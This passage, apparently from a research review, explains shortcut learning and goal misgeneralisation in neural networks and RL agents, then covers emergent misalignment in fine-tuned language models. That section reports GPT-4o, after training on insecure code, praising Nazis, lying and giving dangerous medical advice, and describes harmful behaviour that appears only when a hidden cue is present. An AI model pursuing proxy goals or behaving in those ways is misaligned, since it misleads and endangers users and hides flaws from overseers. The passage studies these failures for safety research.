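meaning that a stronger feature i leaves a weaker response to feature j. The two-feature example behaves in this way. At a given training margin m, the weight on the intended feature is m/(1 + k²), so a cue of size 3 cuts it to a tenth of what it would be if the cue were absent.

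The paper's theorem proves that starvation occurs for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength. It assumes a task with two classes and an extremely wide network, whose output is almost a linear function of its parameters. The experiments are less restricted. In one, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points that required a curved boundary. Shifting the points slightly let a straight line just separate them using the horizontal axis alone, and the network stopped using the vertical axis. Spectral decoupling, a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, restored the curved boundary, while longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not.

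Spectral decoupling stops the strong feature from making the network too confident, which leaves some gradient for the weaker one. It would not help in the two-feature example without counterexamples, because the outputs there depend on the weights only through $w_1 + 3w_2$, so a penalty on the outputs also changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 3. In the experiment, the points contained some evidence that distinguished the two axes, and spectral decoupling let the network use it. No penalty on outputs can supply that evidence if it is missing from the training data.

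Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is as reliable in deployment as in training, ignoring the weaker features keeps the network from fitting noise.

### Simplicity bias and shortcuts

A cue can have an advantage because it is simpler, as well as because it is larger or more frequent. Neural networks tend to prefer simple functions, which researchers call *simplicity bias*. They call the resulting reliance on cues that work in training but aren't part of the intended solution *shortcut learning*. D'Amour and colleagues credit Geirhos and co-workers (2020) with observing that many predictors generalise well to data like the training set, but only some of them solve the problem as intended.

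*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 test by Harshay Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the label. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change its answer. Using larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training or a combination of several networks did not change this.

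The 2026 work revisited this task, using a spectral analysis to identify the most important features, and got a different result. It found that networks can generally use the photographs, so nothing inherent to neural networks forces them to rely on the digit. But nothing in the data showed that the designers wanted a truck detector. If they had wanted a digit classifier, relying on the photographs would have been the mistake.

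*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that simplicity bias generally helps generalisation and that the best strength of the bias depends on the task. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises evidence that untrained networks with random weights already favour simple functions because of activation functions such as ReLU, so training dynamics explain only part of the bias. It also reports that nonlinear networks, especially deep ones, can prefer an easy feature even when a harder one predicts the label better.

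Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when more data should help. They treat learning as compression, which favours the rule with the shortest total length, counting both the bits that describe the rule and the bits needed to encode whatever it fails to predict. As an invented illustration, suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.05 bits of uncertainty per example, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves none. The shortcut has the shorter total up to 20,000 examples, and the intended rule does beyond that. If the shortcut never fails in training, it leaves no uncertainty either, so its total stays shorter however much data the developer collects. They also identify the opposite case, in which an unreliable cue is more complex than the intended rule and limiting the data can keep the model from learning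 the cue. In their tests on a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from feature to feature in the order the theory predicted.

### Does the network still encode the feature it ignores?

A network that relies on a shortcut may never have learned the intended feature, or it may have learned the feature but given it too little weight. The two cases need different remedies. Deep Feature Reweighting, a popular method for removing shortcuts, assumes the second case, in which the network has learned both the shortcut and the intended feature.

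In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) point out that this assumption still lacks a theoretical justification and study a case where it can fail. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match, so neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is the cue, which equals the label in all but a share λ of examples. A network with one hidden layer learns from a stream of fresh examples.

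The cue gains an early lead over the intended feature and grows exponentially. Once it is large, the network is confident about most examples, and this suppresses the growth of the intended feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ is small enough relative to d, the network almost always follows the cue, even when the cue is wrong, and that this remains true after enough training to have learned the intended rule if the cue were absent. The network has then barely learned the intended feature, so reweighting would help little.

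In simulations with d = 100, the intended feature stayed suppressed at λ = 10%, but with more counterexamples (larger λ), several neurons learned it after about 500 steps. The network then split into separate groups of neurons, one for the intended feature and one for the cue, and it never fully unlearned the cue. Reweighting could work in this case, though later training might strengthen the leftover cue again. The evidence comes mainly from the simulations, because the only theoretical support for this case is an idealised calculation.

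*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) supports the early part of this account with a theorem showing that very wide networks also learn the cue faster at first. All of these networks start from random weights. The finding that a cue can prevent a feature from forming applies less directly to pretrained models, which may already encode the intended feature when fine-tuning begins.

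### When a distribution shift separates two goals

In reinforcement learning, the rules that training data cannot tell apart can be goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the kind of shift that reveals which goal a policy has learned. In their running example, designers reward a mouse for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy goal.

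Call one particular maze a level, θ. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return (the total discounted reward) of policy π in that level under the true goal R, and let $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the same for the proxy goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

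A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Most levels with reachable cheese outside the corner are distinguishing, but levels with the cheese in the corner are not. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The shift is dangerous when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

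The reversed examples in the two-feature model correspond to distinguishing levels, and p corresponds to α. The model's limit was the intended rule for any p above zero, so why should the definition treat a small positive α as a problem? Abdel Sadek and colleagues answer that real training finds only approximately optimal policies.

Their first theorem formalises this for ordinary training, which maximises average return on a fixed distribution. It assumes that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that training guarantees only a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, some policy meets this standard, pursues the proxy optimally in deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best return on the true goal there. The policy meets the standard because it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss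 in training is at most α. With α = 1%, β = 100% and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.5 in deployment.

The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but not whether training will find it. The analysis deliberately omits inductive bias. The work on gradient starvation and simplicity bias suggests the risk is greatest when the proxy is the stronger or simpler of the two goals.

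### Average reward and regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare ordinary training with training on *regret*, the gap between a policy's return in a level and the best return possible there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary looks for the distribution of levels Λ on which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those levels. The ideal result is a *minimax regret* policy, which minimises its regret on the worst distribution that the adversary can find:

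$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

If the mouse runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is somewhere else. The adversary therefore presents those levels more often, and nobody has to identify the proxy goal in advance.

Their second theorem states that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return on the true goal in deployment, whatever the values of α and β. The policy can observe the level, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in every level, with zero regret. A policy within ε of this optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the one in deployment. If the policy cannot fully observe the level, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no fixed policy could avoid.

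The guarantee assumes that the adversary can choose from all the levels that may occur in deployment, and that the reward is correct in the rare ones. The paper acknowledges that developers may well get rewards wrong in unusual situations. Much of the improvement over the first theorem comes from these assumptions. In ordinary training, levels that distinguish the two rules appear only as often as the fixed training distribution supplies them, while the ideal adversary can produce as many as it needs.

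An adversary that minimised the policy's return could choose mazes where walls seal off the cheese. Every policy earns nothing in those mazes, so there is nothing to learn from them. A regret-maximising adversary avoids them because their regret is zero. In experiments, training with the return-minimising adversary did not produce policies that performed capably in any levels.

### The maze experiments

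The researchers tested the theory in three grid worlds. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and evaluated each policy on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training drew levels at random from the fixed mixture.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
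| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the policies still did well on ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy on distinguishing levels, which makes these cases of goal misgeneralisation. The thresholds probably depend on details of the design. For example, the researchers encoded the dish in six input channels and the cheese in one to produce a clearer failure, much as the invented cue above had size 3. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that a 2% share of distinguishing levels was enough in CoinRun, the game with the coin.

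The regret-based methods kept a store of levels on which the policy seemed to have high regret and trained on them repeatedly. One method, a form of prioritised level replay, could only reuse levels it had already drawn. Another, ACCEL, also made altered copies by moving walls or the mouse's starting position. In the corner maze, every regret-based method generalised correctly at α = 1%, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. With exact regret values, ACCEL was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000.

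Those exact values came from a program that solved each maze, and developers rarely have such a program for realistic tasks. The practical alternative estimated the best possible return in a level as the highest return any policy had achieved there so far. This worked less well, and in keys and chests it failed badly. Policies rarely got high returns by chance in the distinguishing levels, where chests were scarce, so the method underestimated the regret there. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The regret-based methods also took nearly twice as long to run, because estimating regret required playing extra levels.

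At α = 0, when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ordinary training and the main regret-based methods all misgeneralised. Prioritised replay had no distinguishing levels to store, and ACCEL's original edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers then let ACCEL move the cheese to a random place, or change the numbers of keys and chests, it filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented the failure. They did not have to specify that the corner was the proxy, but they did have to make the cheese's position something ACCEL could change.

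## Experiments with simulated agents

Simulated environments let researchers test these ideas directly. They write the reward function, control every training situation, and can arrange for two rules to earn the same reward during training. They can then change one feature at test time to see which rule the agent learned. The agents usually start from random weights, so no earlier training affects the result, and training takes little enough compute that researchers can train hundreds of them.

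The first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation came in 2022. Researchers later studied how an agent's own behaviour contributes to such failures and, in 2026, whether its training history predicts which goal it will pursue.

### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can handle levels they have not seen. A program generates as many levels as the researcher wants, but it always places the coin at the far right. Training on varied levels teaches an agent to cross difficult ground, but not to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

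Langosco and colleagues exploited this gap in the experiment described earlier, where agents skilfully ran past a coin that was no longer in its usual place beside the right-hand wall. The coin's new positions were random but always within reach. The agents learned from the screen image using PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

To separate the two kinds of failure, the researchers counted how often an agent died or got stuck on ordinary levels, and how often it reached the end without the coin on the changed ones. Because an agent can bump into a coin by accident, they also estimated how often it would miss an invisible one. The trained agents missed the visible coin less often than this estimate, so the coin had some influence on them. When 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents reached the end without the coin much less often, and raising the percentage reduced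 this failure further.

Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with a different algorithm and network. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they collected it only by accident. Varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough to make the agents find coins anywhere. The training data therefore did not have to cover the test positions, as long as it separated the coin from the end of the level.

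Other environments needed more variation. In a maze where the cheese was initially always in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where it could appear. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

An agent that reaches the right-hand end could have learned either to move right or to move to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it walked straight through and kept going right. PPO also trains a "critic", a part of the agent that estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and the coin hardly affected it. The policy and the critic had come to rely on different incidental cues, even though they were trained on the same experience.

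A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a different kind of agent generalised correctly after it continued learning, without reward, on levels from the test environment. This result is useful to developers who can collect examples of deployment situations but cannot score them. It is weaker evidence about situations nobody has sampled.

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which, unlike in CoinRun, the proxy goal did not predict reward perfectly during training. The agent picks up keys, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, agents routinely detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed the reward.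 Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

One possible reason is that agents come across keys more often than they open chests, which makes collecting keys easier to learn. In their work on regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a version with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in mazes that distinguish collecting keys from opening chests. They point out that even the ordinary mazes count slightly against the proxy, because an agent that values keys for their own sake collects some of them too early. This evidence was in the training data but was evidently too weak to change what the agents learned.

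These agents' goal is harder to identify. Langosco and colleagues describe it as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but this summarises the agents' behaviour, not the network's internals. In a small grid world, they could apply their formal criterion, which compares how well a goal-directed agent and an unoptimised policy explain a path. The probability that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent was 99.99%. For a policy that had memorised one route and failed when its starting point moved, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in the video games they had to infer the goal from tests such as the permeable wall.

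### A misleading partner and useless shields

*Goal Misgeneralization* includes the example described earlier of an agent that followed a misleading partner despite observing its own losses. In training, the partner could disappear at random partway through, so the agent also learned to remember the route. The reward depended only on the agent's own visits, but a separate training loss made the network predict the partner's position, which probably made the partner a prominent feature.

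The agent did far worse than a random policy when its partner always chose a wrong sphere. Following a partner had never led to repeated losses in training, so no update had favoured abandoning a partner that caused them. The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners. When the experimenters instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of capability.

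The shield-collecting agents had more informative training data but still learned the wrong priority. They moved around a 14-by-14 grid that started with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An agent gained 1 point for each apple it collected and lost 1 point each time a monster attacked it. If the agent was carrying a shield, the attack destroyed the shield and the monster instead. Shields were therefore worth collecting only while monsters remained.

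Some agents were trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random once the monsters were gone.

The 25-step agents had earned rewards for apples and never for shields, so their experience contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in those short episodes. The gradient depends on differences in score, and the difference between the two rules was small. The 25-step agents ended up collecting more shields than the 200-step agents, but fewer than a policy that always put shields first. Only the episode length had changed in the environment,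 and the agents' own success produced the unfamiliar situation.

Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that never stopped learning. It earned rewards by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few remained. At first, it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more. Once it became competent, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it never recovered. Continued training can correct a failure only after the agent has experienced it, and only if recovery is still possible.

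The researchers designed many of these examples so that the agent would fail, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation occurs in practice. The example with the misleading partner is an exception because it came from an agent that another team had trained for a different purpose.

### When an agent's habits create the cue

In CoinRun, the researchers created the misleading correlation themselves by choosing where to put the coin. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that an agent can create such a correlation through its own behaviour. They call this *policy confounding*.

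The main example is a maze with two goals at the far end, one green and one purple. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It earns 1 point for reaching the matching goal, loses 1 for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 for every step. The agent can always observe its location but sees the signal only once, so it seems to need to remember the colour until it reaches a goal.

Suppose the two signals are equally common, and consider an agent in the upper lane, which leads to the green goal. If it got there by moving at random, it is equally likely to have seen either colour, so the green goal is worth +1 half the time and −1 the other half, or 0 on average. A trained agent, however, learns to go up after a green signal and down after a purple one. If it is in the upper lane, it has always seen green, and the green goal is always worth +1. The agent's location now carries the same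 information as its memory of the signal, so a policy that forgets the signal gets as much reward as one that remembers it.

The formal definition compares these two calculations. Write Φ(s) for the part of the situation s that the policy uses, here the location. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some situation and action a,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same mismatch occurs in the prediction of the next situation. The left-hand side covers only situations that the policy actually reaches. The do-operator on the right comes from causal inference, and it means that the calculation covers every situation with the same value of Φ, however the agent got there.

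At test time, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one lane into the other. An agent that remembers the signal can still find the right goal, but one that relies on its location heads for the wrong one. Averaged over ten runs, agents trained with PPO first improved on the icy maze, then got worse as they committed to their preferred routes. The ice forced them onto paths that were possible in the original maze but that they had stopped taking.

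The training data therefore distinguished the two rules at first but later stopped doing so, because PPO trains only on the current policy's experience. DQN, which stores past experience and keeps training on samples from it, performed optimally on the ice when it stored 100,000 steps, which still included experience from many earlier policies. When it stored only 10,000 steps, its performance on the ice declined too.

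Adding randomness helped in this maze. DQN with the small store kept generalising if 10% of its actions stayed random, and PPO did so if random actions replaced 20% of its choices. But randomness was not enough in another grid, where the agent had to fetch a key before going to a door. There, the agent could learn to treat its location as evidence that it had the key. The problem resembles the collapse in Chen and colleagues' bandit, where the policy almost never tried the action that would have corrected it.

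Suau and colleagues leave open how much policy confounding matters in realistic settings, but they cite earlier evidence that agents in predictable environments can rely on timers, body postures or their own previous actions to decide what to do.

### Predicting goals from training history

These experiments explain a failure after it has happened. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) instead used a description of agents' training to try to predict what the agents would pursue in unfamiliar mazes.

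Their agents moved through randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes, each containing a goal object with a particular colour and shape. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. The goals were black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, which gives 12 possible objects. The researchers first trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals, producing another 96 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps, and each network had 4.8 million parameters.

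Further agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, which the researchers call a distractor. Brown and Young count 298 agents from 190 distinct training pipelines. (The two numbers do not quite fit with their statement that each agent used a single random seed. Since 108 agents trained without distractors, 190 may be the number trained with them.)

Every test maze contained two objects. Adding one new colour and two new shapes gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. For each pair, an agent played 100 episodes, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first or reached neither. In most training mazes without distractors, any rule that led to the only object present would have earned the full reward, so training did little to determine which object the agent would choose in the tests.

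Brown and Young first asked whether each agent's choices were consistent. They gave every object a score and assumed that an agent chooses A over B with probability

$$\sigma(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))$$

This assumption is demanding because an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, must choose A over C about 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences in mazes they had not seen in training. This figure does not yet involve training history, because the scores came from each agent's own choices in other test mazes.

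Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But the balance between shape and colour depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, while one trained on a red diamond mainly preferred red objects.

Goals from the first stage often persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature had appeared in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and partly prevented the agent from learning new preferences. For example, an agent that already pursued red objects developed a much weaker preference for crosses from training on a red cross than an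 untrained agent did, because pursuing red already led it to the goal. This resembles gradient starvation, and a similar effect in animal conditioning is called blocking.

### The latent policy gradient model

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a small model that simulates training without running the large network. They call the method *latent policy gradients*.

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. The object's own colour and shape have the value 1, and the others 0.
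2. Represent the agent by ten hidden numbers w, and give each object the value $v = \varphi \cdot Sw$. The matrix S determines how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how learning about one affects another.
3. Turn the values of the two objects in a maze into choice probabilities. The probability of reaching object a first is $e^{v_a}/(1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b})$, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
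4. Simulate training by moving w along the gradient of the agent's success on its training goal. In a second stage, start from the w that the first stage produced.
5. Compare the predicted choices with the real agents' choices, and adjust S and two other settings until they match as well as possible.

All the agents share these 57 fitted numbers and differ only in the list of goals and distractors that the simulation trains on.

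With one object in the maze, the simulated agent reaches its goal with probability $\Pi = \sigma(v_g)$, and training increases

$$J = \Pi + \tau\,h(\Pi), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The term h is largest when success and failure are equally likely, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The gradient is

$$\nabla_w J = \Pi\,(1 - \Pi)\,(1 - \tau v_g)\,S^{T}\varphi_g$$

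Training therefore always moves w in a direction set by the goal's features and stops when $v_g = 1/\tau$. The fitted value of τ is 0.698, which corresponds to reaching the goal about 81% of the time.

By the end of a stage, the value of any other object φ′ has changed by

$$\Delta v' = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_g\right)\frac{\varphi' \cdot K\varphi_g}{\varphi_g \cdot K\varphi_g}, \qquad K = SS^{T}$$

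where $v_g$ is the goal's value at the start of the stage. The first factor is what remains to be learned about the goal. If earlier training already gives the goal a high value, little remains, and every other value changes less. The second factor measures how similar the other object is to the goal. In the fitted matrix K, crosses have a strength of 8.9, compared with 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black.

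We can use the fitted numbers to work through a few histories by hand. For the table, we assume that all values start at zero and that each stage runs until learning stops.

| Training history | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
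| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

Earlier training on a red diamond reduces the value the agent learns for crosses from 0.97 to 0.36 and more than doubles the value of red. The value of diamonds hardly changes in the second stage, because no diamonds appear there and no gradient directly lowers their value. Reversing the order leaves a much stronger preference for crosses. Brown and Young observed the same dependence on order in the real agents when the two goals shared a feature, but no strong effect when they did not.

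The equations also show what a distractor does. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red diamond. Write $\Pi_g$, $\Pi_d$ and $\Pi_0$ for the probabilities of reaching the goal, the distractor and neither. The gradient then pushes on the three features in proportion to

$$\text{cross: } 1 - \Pi_g, \qquad \text{diamond: } -\Pi_d, \qquad \text{red: } 1 - \Pi_g - \Pi_d = \Pi_0$$

Once the agent nearly always reaches one of the two objects, training almost stops pushing it towards red, because red no longer helps to tell the goal from the distractor. Training still pushes it towards crosses and away from diamonds.

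### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choice frequencies with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They compared their model with versions that ignored part of the history.

| Model | Loss on held-out pipelines | Loss on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
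| Both goals at once, ignoring their order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

A method that gives each object one score can achieve a loss of 0.092 at best, and only with separate scores for every agent. On the full dataset, the shared model achieves about 79% of the possible improvement over assigning equal probabilities.

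In 87.71% of pairs with a clear difference, the model correctly identified the object that the agent reached more often. Those predictions included the chance of reaching neither object. When the researchers removed that outcome and compared only the two objects, accuracy was 79.03%. The version given only the last stage scored 77.28% with that outcome included and 71.69% without it. The researchers measured these accuracies on the data they used to fit the models, but the loss barely rose on held-out pipelines, so overfitting probably explains little of the full model's accuracy.

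The last column of the table is stronger evidence that the simulated gradients capture something real. A model fitted only to one-stage agents had no examples of a preference persisting or blocking another, yet it predicted the two-stage agents far better than chance and better than a model given only the last goal. A model fitted to agents trained without distractors also predicted agents trained with them, with a loss of 0.154.

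Ignoring the order of an agent's training goals raised the loss on held-out pipelines by only about 0.002, so most of the benefit came from knowing which goals the agent had trained on. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but explains little of the variation, and that their model may not fully describe this effect. Their results are good evidence that earlier training matters, but weaker evidence that its order does.

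These particular preferences may not carry over to other environments. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour outweighed shape. This is consistent with the latent policy gradient model, which allows some colours to be stronger than some shapes, as red is stronger than diamond. But it means researchers would have to measure each feature's strength again in a new environment.

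Brown and Young tested only one kind of network, one algorithm and at most two stages of training. With one random seed per agent, they could not directly measure how much agents with identical histories differ, although the many similar pipelines partly compensate. They also assumed that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suited mazes whose objects they had built from a known list of colours and shapes. To apply the method to a language model, they would first have to find out which features of its training situations play the role of colour and shape.

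## Fine-tuning experiments: behaviour that spreads and behaviour tied to a cue

A request for Python code differs from a request for advice in topic, wording, formatting, length and apparent purpose. When developers fine-tune a language model on such requests, any new behaviour it learns could depend on any of these features, or on none.

In some experiments, fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples of one narrow bad habit made it give harmful answers on almost any subject. In others, similar training left the model's everyday answers intact, and harmful ones appeared only when a prompt resembled the training data. The second outcome is harder to detect, because a developer who doesn't know the cue may test the model at length without ever using it.

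### Insecure code and harmful answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and co-workers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for help with a programming task, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had neither requested nor been warned about. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and co-workers named this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task.

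The standard test consists of eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would choose if someone granted it one wish. Another language model acts as the judge and rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on these eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance, so the choice of questions changes the rate by a factor of about three.

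Betley and co-workers also trained two control models. One learned from secure code written in response to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but in its training data, users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control became broadly misaligned on the standard test. The second control is more informative because only the requests differed from those in the original training data. Betley and co-workers suggested that flaws in the code imply a malicious assistant only when the user hasn't requested them.

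Other researchers have since produced similar effects with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of cheating on tests. Harmless training data can also change a model's apparent identity. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which outdated bird taxonomy had this effect.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Whether one training example changes the answer to an unrelated question depends, for a small step, on two gradients. Suppose a step of size η makes the answer y to a training prompt x more probable. The log-probability of another answer y′ to another prompt x′ then changes by approximately

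$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the second answer also becomes more probable, whatever the two prompts are about.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for this similarity in a Qwen model and a Mistral model trained on the insecure code. They collected each model's harmful answers to non-programming questions and compared their gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example was more similar to the harmful answers than a randomly chosen secure one 60% of the time in Qwen and 87% of the time in Mistral (chance is 50%). Because these gradients came from models that had already become misaligned, they show that insecure code and harmful answers are linked in such models, but not that the link guided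 training from the start.

Nadaf examined a model before any harmful fine-tuning to compare two explanations for why narrow training changes unrelated behaviour. The first is that the model treats bad answers as evidence about what kind of author is writing, and its revised estimate affects every topic. The second is that the updates that serve the narrow task happen to run along directions that also govern unrelated behaviour. The first explanation requires the model to have a representation of the author that spans many topics before fine-tuning begins.

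Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses twice, each time after a different *system prompt* (an instruction that a developer places before the conversation). One prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the response text was identical, any difference in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads) reflected the description of the speaker. The main directions of this difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, with an average overlap of 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.

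Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is fairly strong evidence that a pre-existing representation of a reckless speaker can spread misaligned behaviour across topics. But removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not separate learning that behaviour from its spread to other topics. It also covered only one model.

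A further test by Nadaf gave a weaker result. In 69% of 75 groups of test prompts, the first update on insecure code shifted probability towards misaligned answers more than the first update on the educational version did. But the difference was only about 7% of the shift that both updates shared, and by a scale-free measure an update on benign chat produced a larger shift than either. The difference also did not predict which models would behave worse. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the original ordering.

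### How far it spreads

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied what strengthens or weakens the spread of misalignment in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned two Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several narrow datasets. In most cases, the better a model fitted its training data, the more misaligned it became on other questions.

They also tried different schedules for changing the step size, hoping to find a model that learned risky financial advice just as well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. With more than 200 test questions, the largest such advantage was only about 2 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. This agrees with a finding by Soligo and co-workers, as summarised by Reddy and colleagues, that a broadly misaligned solution is more stable and has a lower loss than one confined to the training task. However, the schedules covered only a small part of what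 a developer could vary, and the data stayed the same.

The spread is also uneven across questions, and the model's earlier tendencies explain some of this variation. Zhang and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores with those of the pretrained model, before any safety training. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the two sets of scores correlated significantly in six of seven fine-tuned models, with an average correlation of about 0.3. On the 24 questions from the original research, none of 16 models showed a significant correlation in average scores, but a sample that small could reveal only a strong correlation. In another test, a prompt's activations before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards.

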